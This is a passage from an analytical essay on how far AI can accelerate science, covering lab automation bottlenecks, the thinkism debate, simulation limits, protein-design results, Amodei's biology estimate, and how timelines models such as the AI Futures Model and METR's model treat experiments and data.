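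*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on monitoring liquid-handling robots, warns that such failures are worse in a self-driving laboratory because each round builds on the last. A person who got a strange result might look at the plate, but nobody can inspect every well when a laboratory fills thousands of them. Contamination is also dangerous because traces of one sample in the next can produce a plausible result, which the software may then pursue for several rounds.

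The review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes that physical problems such as clogged dispensers, drifting instruments and ageing reagents stop these laboratories more often than slightly poor choices of experiment do. If so, better planning alone won't make them much more productive. A more capable AI could still help by noticing that a result looks wrong and asking for a control experiment, as Google's agents did.

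Other faults are obvious but hard for a robot to fix. According to *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), engineers often program robot arms to move between exact positions, so a dropped vial or a missing holder can halt a run. Wu and colleagues had people control the robot remotely to fix such faults, using a camera on its wrist and a joystick-like controller. The control software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) restarts a run automatically after most unexpected faults, but calls for a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row.

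Robots need examples of failures to learn to recover by themselves, and *LabRobFail* (2026) identifies a shortage of these examples as a main obstacle. Existing datasets mostly show robots succeeding, so *LabRobFail* uses a simulated chemistry laboratory that causes faults on purpose. This should help with common accidents such as dropped vials, but a simulator can include only the faults its designers thought of.

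Much laboratory equipment is also designed for human users. In the A-Lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. A laboratory has to solve such problems only once if it repeats one procedure, but it faces new ones each time it changes its methods.

### What would have to be built

Robots can already run some experiments on a large scale. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can carry out up to 2.2 million experiments a week in Salt Lake City. But these experiments are all similar: robots treat cells in tiny wells and photograph them. To stop limiting research in general, robots would have to switch between many procedures with little reprogramming, handle unfamiliar containers and confirm that each step had worked. Manufacturers would also have to build instruments that software can operate, with common standards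 for connecting them. The US National Science Foundation is trying to set such standards.

AI may soon take over some of the work people do to prepare these systems. Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write robot protocols because they wanted it to focus on the biology. Writing and debugging protocols is mostly programming, and AI has improved quickly at programming. People would still have to make cell extract, refill machines and clean up spills.

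Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In December 2025, the US Department of Energy opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington state. A thousand systems at that price would cost $47 billion, less than 5% of the roughly $1 trillion that US companies spend on research and development each year, according to Erdil and Barnett. Smaller systems can be much cheaper. The Innovative Genomics Institute studies the gut microbes of cattle with a $1 million setup that needs only one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Running costs would still be considerable. Smith and colleagues found that reagents and other supplies cost more than staff in this kind of laboratory.

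Estimates of how long this will take are little more than informed impressions. Smith and colleagues expect automated experiments to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within "just a few years". Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, said in 2026 that his company's automation was roughly where Waymo's cars had been five years earlier. At the same pace of improvement, it would reach Waymo's 2026 level in about 2031, working well in familiar settings but still needing people when something unusual happened. Both estimates come from people who build or sell these systems. King, who has worked on robot scientists for more than twenty years, writes that AI is ahead of schedule to make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. That goal requires much more than good robots, so his assessment gives only a loose idea of when such robots might arrive.

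Technicians working under direction could take on some of the work much sooner, because they need no new machines. If a laboratory's scientists now spend 40% of their time at the bench, the laboratory could get most of its 2.5-fold increase as soon as AI could do the other 60% of their work, provided it had enough equipment and supplies. A tenfold increase would require four times as many people at the bench, so the laboratory would have to recruit and train them or wait for robots that could do the same range of work.

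## Whether reasoning and simulation can replace physical experiments

Robots and technicians let a laboratory run more experiments, whereas an AI that could predict results or choose experiments better would reduce the number the laboratory needs to run. People were debating how large that reduction could be well before today's AI existed.

### Two essays from 2008

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly attacked a scenario then popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. In it, a superhuman AI works out within hours how proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. A few days later it has molecules that assemble themselves into tiny machines.

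Kelly calls the belief behind such stories "thinkism", the idea that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Getting that data takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly expects simulations to help, but researchers have to check them against the real systems, which change at their own pace.

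Four months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about how much a mind can learn from very little data. In a world where people are much cleverer on average, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit (a single yes-or-no signal) per second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. By the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

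Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Even within this limit, twenty yes-or-no results that each halved the possibilities would pick out one hypothesis from a million.

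The essays conflict less than they seem to. Kelly writes mainly about facts that nobody has recorded, while Yudkowsky writes mainly about how much people overlook in the data they already have. Even Yudkowsky's characters eventually read the aliens' physics papers and get the aliens' laboratories to make proteins for them.

There is some evidence that scientists overlook a lot. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. Before publishing the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent for research. Within two days, it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own answer listed first. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments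 to find out which explanation was right.

### Deducing physics from an apple

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's example. The first few frames of a video carry a lot of information, and an AI might infer from two or three of them that the world has three dimensions and contains objects that can accelerate. Each later frame adds less, because it shows almost the same thing as the one before.

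The frames also lack what an AI would need to establish Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's theory. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. If they are half a metre apart, their attraction is a few trillionths of a newton, enough to move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The AI could explain the fall by gravity only if it assumed that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple was out of view, and it would be simpler to assume that the camera was on an accelerating spaceship.

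To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence for general relativity came from a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. Titotal's essay also includes pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

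A reader objected in the comments that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same force between everyday objects, so observing that force would not favour Newton's. The reader added that a superintelligence might even find Einstein's theory simpler. Titotal doubted this because Newton's equation is shorter and easier to compute, but the reader replied that a law can be simple to state and still hard to run on a computer. This part of the dispute is about which hypotheses an AI would think of. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among them, and an AI could not rely on it until some observation had ruled out the alternatives.

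A real AI could read every published measurement, so it would start with far more data than three frames. Titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the known laws of physics much faster than people did, but thinks it would have needed the same experiments.

### What simulations can calculate

An AI that knew the relevant laws might calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it. Physicists have known the basic law behind most of chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, for a century. But they can't solve it exactly for most materials, because every electron affects every other. Suppose a program represents space as a grid with ten points along each of three dimensions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 1,000^28 = 10^84 possible arrangements, which is more than the number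 of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. In titotal's field, they often calculate a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. If the simulation includes 100 electrons, a supercomputer might take one minute with a fast method and 100 minutes with a more accurate one. With ten times as many electrons, the fast method takes 1,000 times as long, or about 17 hours, and the more accurate one takes 10,000 times as long, or almost two years.

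The faster method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. When Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested a thorough version of the more accurate method in 2006, its results were still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Researchers may find better approximations, and quantum computers might eventually help with some of these problems, but nobody knows how much either will improve the calculations.

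Machine learning can sometimes avoid the calculation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from shapes that experimenters had measured, and it succeeded where decades of physics-based modelling had not. AI has therefore largely solved the first problem in the scenario Kelly criticized, but this has not led to the self-assembling machines. A protein's shape doesn't fully determine what it does inside a cell, and biologists have no comparable collection of measurements for most questions about living bodies.

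Calculations usually describe an idealised sample, whereas real silicon contains impurities and real patients differ in age, genes and medical history. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes "real time" among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. If nobody can simulate a system precisely enough, experiments on it can run only as fast as the system itself changes. The paper's examples of such systems include the weather, living organisms and economies.

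Inaccurate simulations can still save a lot of laboratory work. A rough calculation might rule out 90% of a thousand candidate materials, and a slower, more accurate one might rule out most of the rest, so the laboratory would have to make only a few.

### Fewer experiments or shorter ones

AI could reduce the time a project spends on experiments by choosing better experiments, so that the project needs fewer, or by shortening each one. The following example uses invented numbers to compare choosing better experiments with thinking faster.

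Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, three for thinking and design and seven for trials, and one programme in ten succeeds. If AI did the thinking and design instantly, a programme would still take seven years. If AI instead raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, each programme would still take ten years, but the expected number of programmes per success would fall from 10 to about 3.3.

The time this saves depends on whether the attempts run one after another or at the same time. The last column of the table assumes a company runs ten programmes at once and starts another ten only if all ten fail.

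| | Years per attempt | Expected attempts per success | Expected years to first success, one at a time | Expected years to first success, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 100 | 15.4 |
| Instant thinking | 7 | 10 | 70 | 10.7 |
| 30% success rate | 10 | 3.3 | 33 | 10.3 |
| Both | 7 | 3.3 | 23 | 7.2 |

Better choices save far more time than instant thinking when drug programmes run one at a time, but about the same amount when ten run at once. Ten programmes with a 10% success rate already have a 65% chance of producing at least one drug, and a 30% success rate raises this to 97%. Even with perfect choices, the first drug would take at least seven years, because its trials take that long.

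Better choices would still save a lot of money. Three programmes with a 30% success rate have about the same chance of producing a drug as ten with a 10% rate. A fixed budget for trials would therefore yield about three times as many drugs, even if the first arrived only a little earlier.

Unlike the programmes in the example, many real ones fail early, so a failure usually takes less than ten years. Failures can also have a common cause. If ten drugs all rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, testing all ten is hardly better than testing one, and an AI that proposed a different theory would help more than the table indicates. Success rates are also lower than in the example, at about one in sixteen for drugs that enter human trials.

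### Evidence that AI chooses well

AI can already choose computing experiments more efficiently than human experts, but the evidence for physical experiments is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures of small proteins that should bind to each target. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

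According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their targets. At that rate, a laboratory must test about nine designs for each one that binds. If every target were equally hard, testing 20 designs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Proteins with random sequences would almost never bind, so the software had replaced most of the trial and error. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, achieved 19% in its original paper, but the figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

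GPT-6 did much better when it began with proteins that already worked. In a second round of tests, it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. When it redesigned parts of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. Nature or laboratory work had already selected the starting proteins for binding, so less of the design problem remained to be solved.

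Google DeepMind describes a smaller comparison between an AI and an expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs had been picked at random to be the ones that worked, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

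All of these were laboratory tests on proteins or cells. A company can run many such tests at once, so a higher success rate saves it more money than time. Choosing better candidates could save far more time in human trials, where one failure can take years, but there is much less evidence that AI can do this. A protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

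In *Conjecture Machines*, for which it interviewed ten of its own researchers and engineers, Google DeepMind argues that testing ideas has become the new limit on scientific progress. AI agents have made ideas easy to generate, but testing them remains slow and expensive in most fields, and the gap between generating and testing is growing. Even the catalysts or materials that an AI scores most highly are only leads until someone makes and measures them. Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories, but it admits that they suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. The company sells AI as a way to speed up science, which makes its admission that laboratory work limits the speed of much of science somewhat more credible.

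More ideas help only if an AI can also identify the good ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI increases the number of ideas from 20 to 2,000. If the AI ranks them no better than chance, the ten tests will succeed about as often as before. If it ranks them well, the top ten of 2,000 should be much better than the top ten of 20.

A reader of Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests checking an AI system's rankings by testing two or three low-ranked ideas in the laboratory alongside the top ones and comparing how often each group succeeds. The reader points out that the developers of Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness, had checked its rankings only against experts' preferences and for consistency. Laboratory tests would be more useful because they would measure whether higher-ranked ideas succeed more often,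 though a screen would need many candidates for the difference to be meaningful.

### How far experiments can shrink

Some biological experiments are slow because organisms take time to breed and age. Blekhman notes that breeding mice with the right genes can take many months, and that some animal models of disease give no useful result until the animals are old. But laboratories also spend a lot of time waiting for other things, as Ginkgo's did during GPT-5's protein experiments.

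Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. The example also shows that much of the delay was avoidable. However, a one-day test can only show a drug's immediate effect on a mouse, not whether the mouse will live longer.

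Human trials also include avoidable delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes much of their slowness to testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a very large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect could be tested on about a ninth as many patients.

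Regulators also approve drugs more easily when the benefits are large. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But this was an unusually favourable case, because the virus spread so fast that many people in the trials were soon exposed to it and researchers could compare the groups early. With a slow disease, a trial of a more effective drug may need fewer patients, but doctors may still have to follow each of them for years.

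For drugs against ageing, the wait could be decades. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell tests, animal models or simulations that predict long-term effects in people. Kelly's point about simulations applies here too, because researchers can't trust a blood test to measure how much a treatment will extend life until they have compared its results with how long people actually lived. They might do this quickly with blood samples and medical records from decades ago. If nobody collected the right samples, they would have to start collecting them now and wait to see how long people live.

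### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei also estimates how much AI could speed up biology as a whole. He starts from the economic idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay fixed. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what would limit the work once intelligence was plentiful.

Amodei lists five such limits. Cells, animals and hardware respond at their own speed. Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few collider results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and governments impose constraints. Physics also sets limits, such as how many transistors can fit on a chip.

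These limits can loosen over time. An AI might develop a test on cells that replaces an animal experiment, or help people build a larger particle accelerator sooner. Amodei therefore expects the other inputs to limit AI heavily at first and less later, although the limits set by the laws of physics will remain.

Dario Amodei estimates that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct experiments. He argues that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as genome sequencing. He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

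Amodei gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits such discoveries more than experiments do. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many came from small projects that few people thought promising. Most don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once. Some could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists have known about since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be a general tool for editing genes.

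The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences in the 1980s, but experiments didn't show until 2007 that bacteria use them to defend themselves against viruses. The gene-editing tool followed about five years later. Cleverer researchers might have run the crucial experiments sooner, but for most of the 25 years before the tool was developed, nobody had the results that made it an obvious idea.

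Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. Both would require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. The time span matters because some discoveries depend on a series of experiments that takes several years, however capable the AI is. AI could not complete any of these discoveries within one year, but over a decade it could pursue a great many of them in parallel.

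For medicine, the estimate therefore depends heavily on how long trials take. Under Amdahl's law, a ten-year drug programme can be made ten times faster only if at most one year of it cannot be shortened. Amodei expects development to take about a year per drug, which would leave time for several rounds in which each new drug benefits from the results of the last. If trials still took seven years, a decade would have room for only one round, and any drug that entered trials after the third year would miss the deadline. Trial length matters less for his estimate of progress in laboratory techniques, which don't need human trials.

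Blekhman cites Amodei's prediction as an example of unrealistic expectations. By Amdahl's law, speeding up reading and hypothesis generation can hardly shorten a project if those tasks take up only 5% of it. This is a good argument about AI that only helps with reading and analysis, but Amodei explicitly describes an AI that performs or directs nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new ways to take measurements. His tenfold figure is a guess, as he says himself, and no experiment has yet tested an AI with that much responsibility.

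### Estimating one technology at a time

A single figure for all of biology cannot reflect the difference between a protein that has to bind a target and a drug that has to slow ageing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes making estimates for specific technologies instead. Researchers would first define a technology precisely, then state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what robots they control. They would then estimate how long these workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

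The proposal responds to claims such as Ajeya Cotra's that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would make AI far more capable than human experts, but objects that forecasters have rarely worked out how hard such technologies would be to develop.

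Earlier work has mostly addressed other questions. Economists have estimated how AI might affect economic growth, but even a hundredfold increase in a country's output would not show whether anyone had learned to build nanotechnology. Some forecasters point out that fruit fly populations can double within days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories could. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

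Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting that forecasters start with a weaker system, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If these AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. A negative result would be less conclusive, because a smarter AI might find a method that the weaker ones missed. But the result would still show which ability the forecast depends on.

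Epoch AI also cites historical predictions that succeeded. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a network of communication satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they came true. They are also better evidence that people can predict what is possible than that they can predict how long it will take. Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out the 41-year wait from his equation, and the last step of the proposal usually requires an estimate of duration.

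Durations are probably easiest to estimate when engineers already understand the technology and most of the remaining work is construction, as with solar panels. In biology, the results of early experiments determine which later ones are needed, so nobody can list all the steps in advance. Forecasters could still estimate a range for how many rounds of experiments must happen in sequence, and multiply it by the length of a round.

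For example, suppose two projects each need ten rounds of experiments. The first aims to design a protein that binds a target, and each round takes a week, so the experiments take ten weeks. The second aims to find a drug that extends the lives of mice. Mice typically live for two to three years, so following them from birth to death in each round takes 20 to 30 years in total. Researchers could shorten each round by starting with old mice, but they would learn less about treatments that have to begin early in life. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only two rounds would cut the mouse project to four to six years. An AI that thought a thousand times faster but still needed ten rounds would save only the time between rounds.

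## How forecasting models treat experiments and data

Most published forecasts of when research will be automated come from models that treat AI research as a whole instead of counting the experiments that each technology needs. Nearly all of these models include computing power, and several include experiments run on computers, but hardly any include real-world data or physical experiments. An input missing from a model can still affect the forecast date, because forecasters often adjust the model's result by hand and the past trends they extend already reflect some of that input's effects.

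### From biological anchors to GATE

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated when companies could afford to train a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. The cost of training depended partly on the horizon length, which is how long the network has to work before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that practises day-long projects gets one result per day of work. If predicting a word took one second and both networks needed the same number of results, training on the projects would take 86,400 times as much computation. The report's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050.

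Horizon length was an early way to include slow feedback in a forecast. It represents longer waits as a need for more chips, which makes sense if a computer can simulate a day's work in minutes. But more chips don't speed up feedback from a cell culture. The calculation also assumes that the network has something to train on.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, also known as the Full Takeoff Model, took its training requirement from biological anchors and added AI's own contribution to AI research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run it with their own parameters. The model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) AI needs to go from performing 20% of the tasks to performing all of them. The pace of research depends on the share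 of tasks that AI performs, the computing power that runs the AI workers, and the computing power available for experiments. With Davidson's original settings, the model forecast AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and newer data move the median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the wider economy. As AI takes over more work, output grows and funds more chips, while research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The model includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive. For example, doubling the number of chip factories in one year costs more per factory than doing so over ten. With the median settings, the model projects AGI in 2034.

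Adjustment costs add some real-world delay to the forecast, but that delay comes from construction, not experiments. Davidson's model and GATE both include hardware research, which in practice involves making and testing new chips, but neither tracks how long those tests take or has a term for real-world data.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the models behind AI 2027. The new model simulates an AI company in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it qualifies as an Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves its research taste until it qualifies as a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly AI becomes superintelligent.

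Computing experiments matter at every stage. The company divides its chips in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. The constant-elasticity formula then combines coding labour and experiment compute to calculate how much experimental work the company gets done. Both inputs have diminishing returns. With the default settings, 100 times as much coding labour counts as only 10 times as much, and 10 times as much experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

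The default elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labour would give only a finite speed-up. The forecasters are very unsure how large it would be, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201.

Research taste isn't subject to this ceiling, because the model multiplies experimental work by taste. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. If unlimited coding made a team of median researchers five times faster, giving the team that top researcher's taste as well would bring the speedup to 18.5 times with the same chips. AI's taste can keep improving beyond that level. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 38% chance that better taste alone, without more chips or coders, would keep accelerating progress until it approached physical limits.

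This makes experiments less of a constraint in the model than the ceiling on coding suggests, and perhaps less of one than they really are. In the model, AI's taste depends only on effective compute. Human researchers acquire taste largely by running experiments, and their old experience becomes less useful as the field moves on. If AI learns taste the same way, a shortage of experiments would limit its taste as well.

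The AI Futures Model leaves out physical experiments and the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. It implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, so in the model, a company that makes its algorithms ten times more efficient never has to wait for better training data.

Lifland, who helped build the model, thinks data could be either more or less of a bottleneck than this. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen timelines a little, at least where AI companies can't rely fully on synthetic data. With his settings, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

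Data accounted for only part of this new delay, and Lifland didn't say how much. His other main reason was that the model probably contained mistakes and left out things nobody had thought of. He had made a similar allowance before. The AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he preferred 2030, which he later judged to have been the better forecast.

For the period after the Automated Coder, Lifland adjusted the model in the opposite direction, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He did so mainly because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the economy in general. Leaving out the physical world can therefore make a forecast too fast, if an AI company's research has to wait for new chips, or too slow, if AI helps to build them.

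### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount.

A later update changed how the model estimates that date. The December version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes skilled humans when an AI can complete it half the time. The forecasters came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21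 months.

The updated model also simulates the leading company's training runs. In the December version, a better algorithm improved the AI as soon as someone found it, whereas in practice the company has to train a model with it first. Adding this delay made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead added an allowance for other delays that the equations might miss. In a quarter of his simulations, at least six months pass between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, the AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland again gave data bottlenecks as a reason to expect later dates than the model's.

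The November forecasts followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

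Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about AI's help gives mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, largely because most of them already had AI with the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

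None of these methods has a separate term for data, and the AI Futures Model still uses its old assumption. Lifland's 2025 adjustment of about a year and a half can no longer apply in full, since adding it to a date in mid-2027 would give the end of 2028, but a proportional adjustment could. In December 2025, he lengthened a wait of about five years by roughly a third. Adding a third to the ten months between November 2026 and September 2027 would move the date only to December 2027. Whether that is enough depends on what causes the delay. If a company has to record year-long projects, the recording will take a year however near the forecast date is.

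### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see why it gives a particular date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, reduces them to eight. The central equation, from February 2026, gives the rate at which AI software improves:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does 90% of all tasks, ten times as many people are available for each remaining task, which is why the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponent α is below 1 because extra people help less and less, and ζ is below 1 because the same is true of extra computing power. The exponent β represents how much harder software becomes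 to improve as it gets better.

A second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises after that. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. With Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold for the share to rise from 50% to 99%. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, the rise would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full simulations, in which growth rates change and AI can do 25% to 50% of the tasks at the start, give a median date in 2032 for reaching 99%.

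This model includes computing experiments only as part of C. It leaves out physical experiments and real-world data, but a lack of data could appear as a limit on f, because people would still have to do the tasks that AI cannot learn. The following calculation is an illustration, not one of Kwa's results. Suppose computing power and the number of researchers stay fixed, and α is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, research effort rises by a factor of 100^0.25, or about 3.2, compared with no automation. If missing data limit AI to 95% of the tasks, the factor is 20^0.25, or about 2.1.

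The cap therefore reduces research effort by a third. The reduction would be the same fraction with any amount of computing power, because the equation multiplies the two terms.

Both gains are small compared with the 300-fold to 3,000-fold increase in research output that most of Kwa's simulations give for 2035. Much of that increase comes from the assumed growth in computing power, roughly a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035. With ζ at 0.7, this growth would multiply research effort by about 125 without any automation. The date therefore depends fairly little on the balance between labour and computing, as Kwa also found, but only because both are growing fast.

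Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His idea of a wall includes slower growth in computing and labour, no new breakthroughs, and AI companies finding nothing useful to spend more resources on. A severe shortage of data would count as one. The model estimates when research becomes automated if no such shortage occurs, but it has no equation for the probability of a shortage.

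Some of Kwa's other assumptions are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never automates every task and cannot compensate for the tasks it is unable to do. The main less cautious assumption is that labour and computing power substitute for each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, so there is no limit to what adding more of either can achieve. Kwa argues this makes little difference over the period in question, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold.

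### Data and narrow abilities

Cunningham and colleagues explicitly include data in their model, which represents AI progress as a network of inputs and outputs. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Algorithms and training compute make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without more chips or people.

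An example with invented numbers shows how data could matter. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 1% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.7% faster. This feedback loop has a strength of 0.7. If the effect of existing algorithms adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Now suppose good training data run short, so that 1% better algorithms make AI only 0.8% more capable. The loop weakens to 0.56, the total falls to 0.96, and progress fades.

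Nobody has measured how much a shortage of data would weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite one paper that predicts no shortage, on the grounds that most advances in algorithms let models learn more from the same data. They also cite an essay that argues most of those advances were really improvements in the data. They found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and their numerical test of whether progress is accelerating does not include data.

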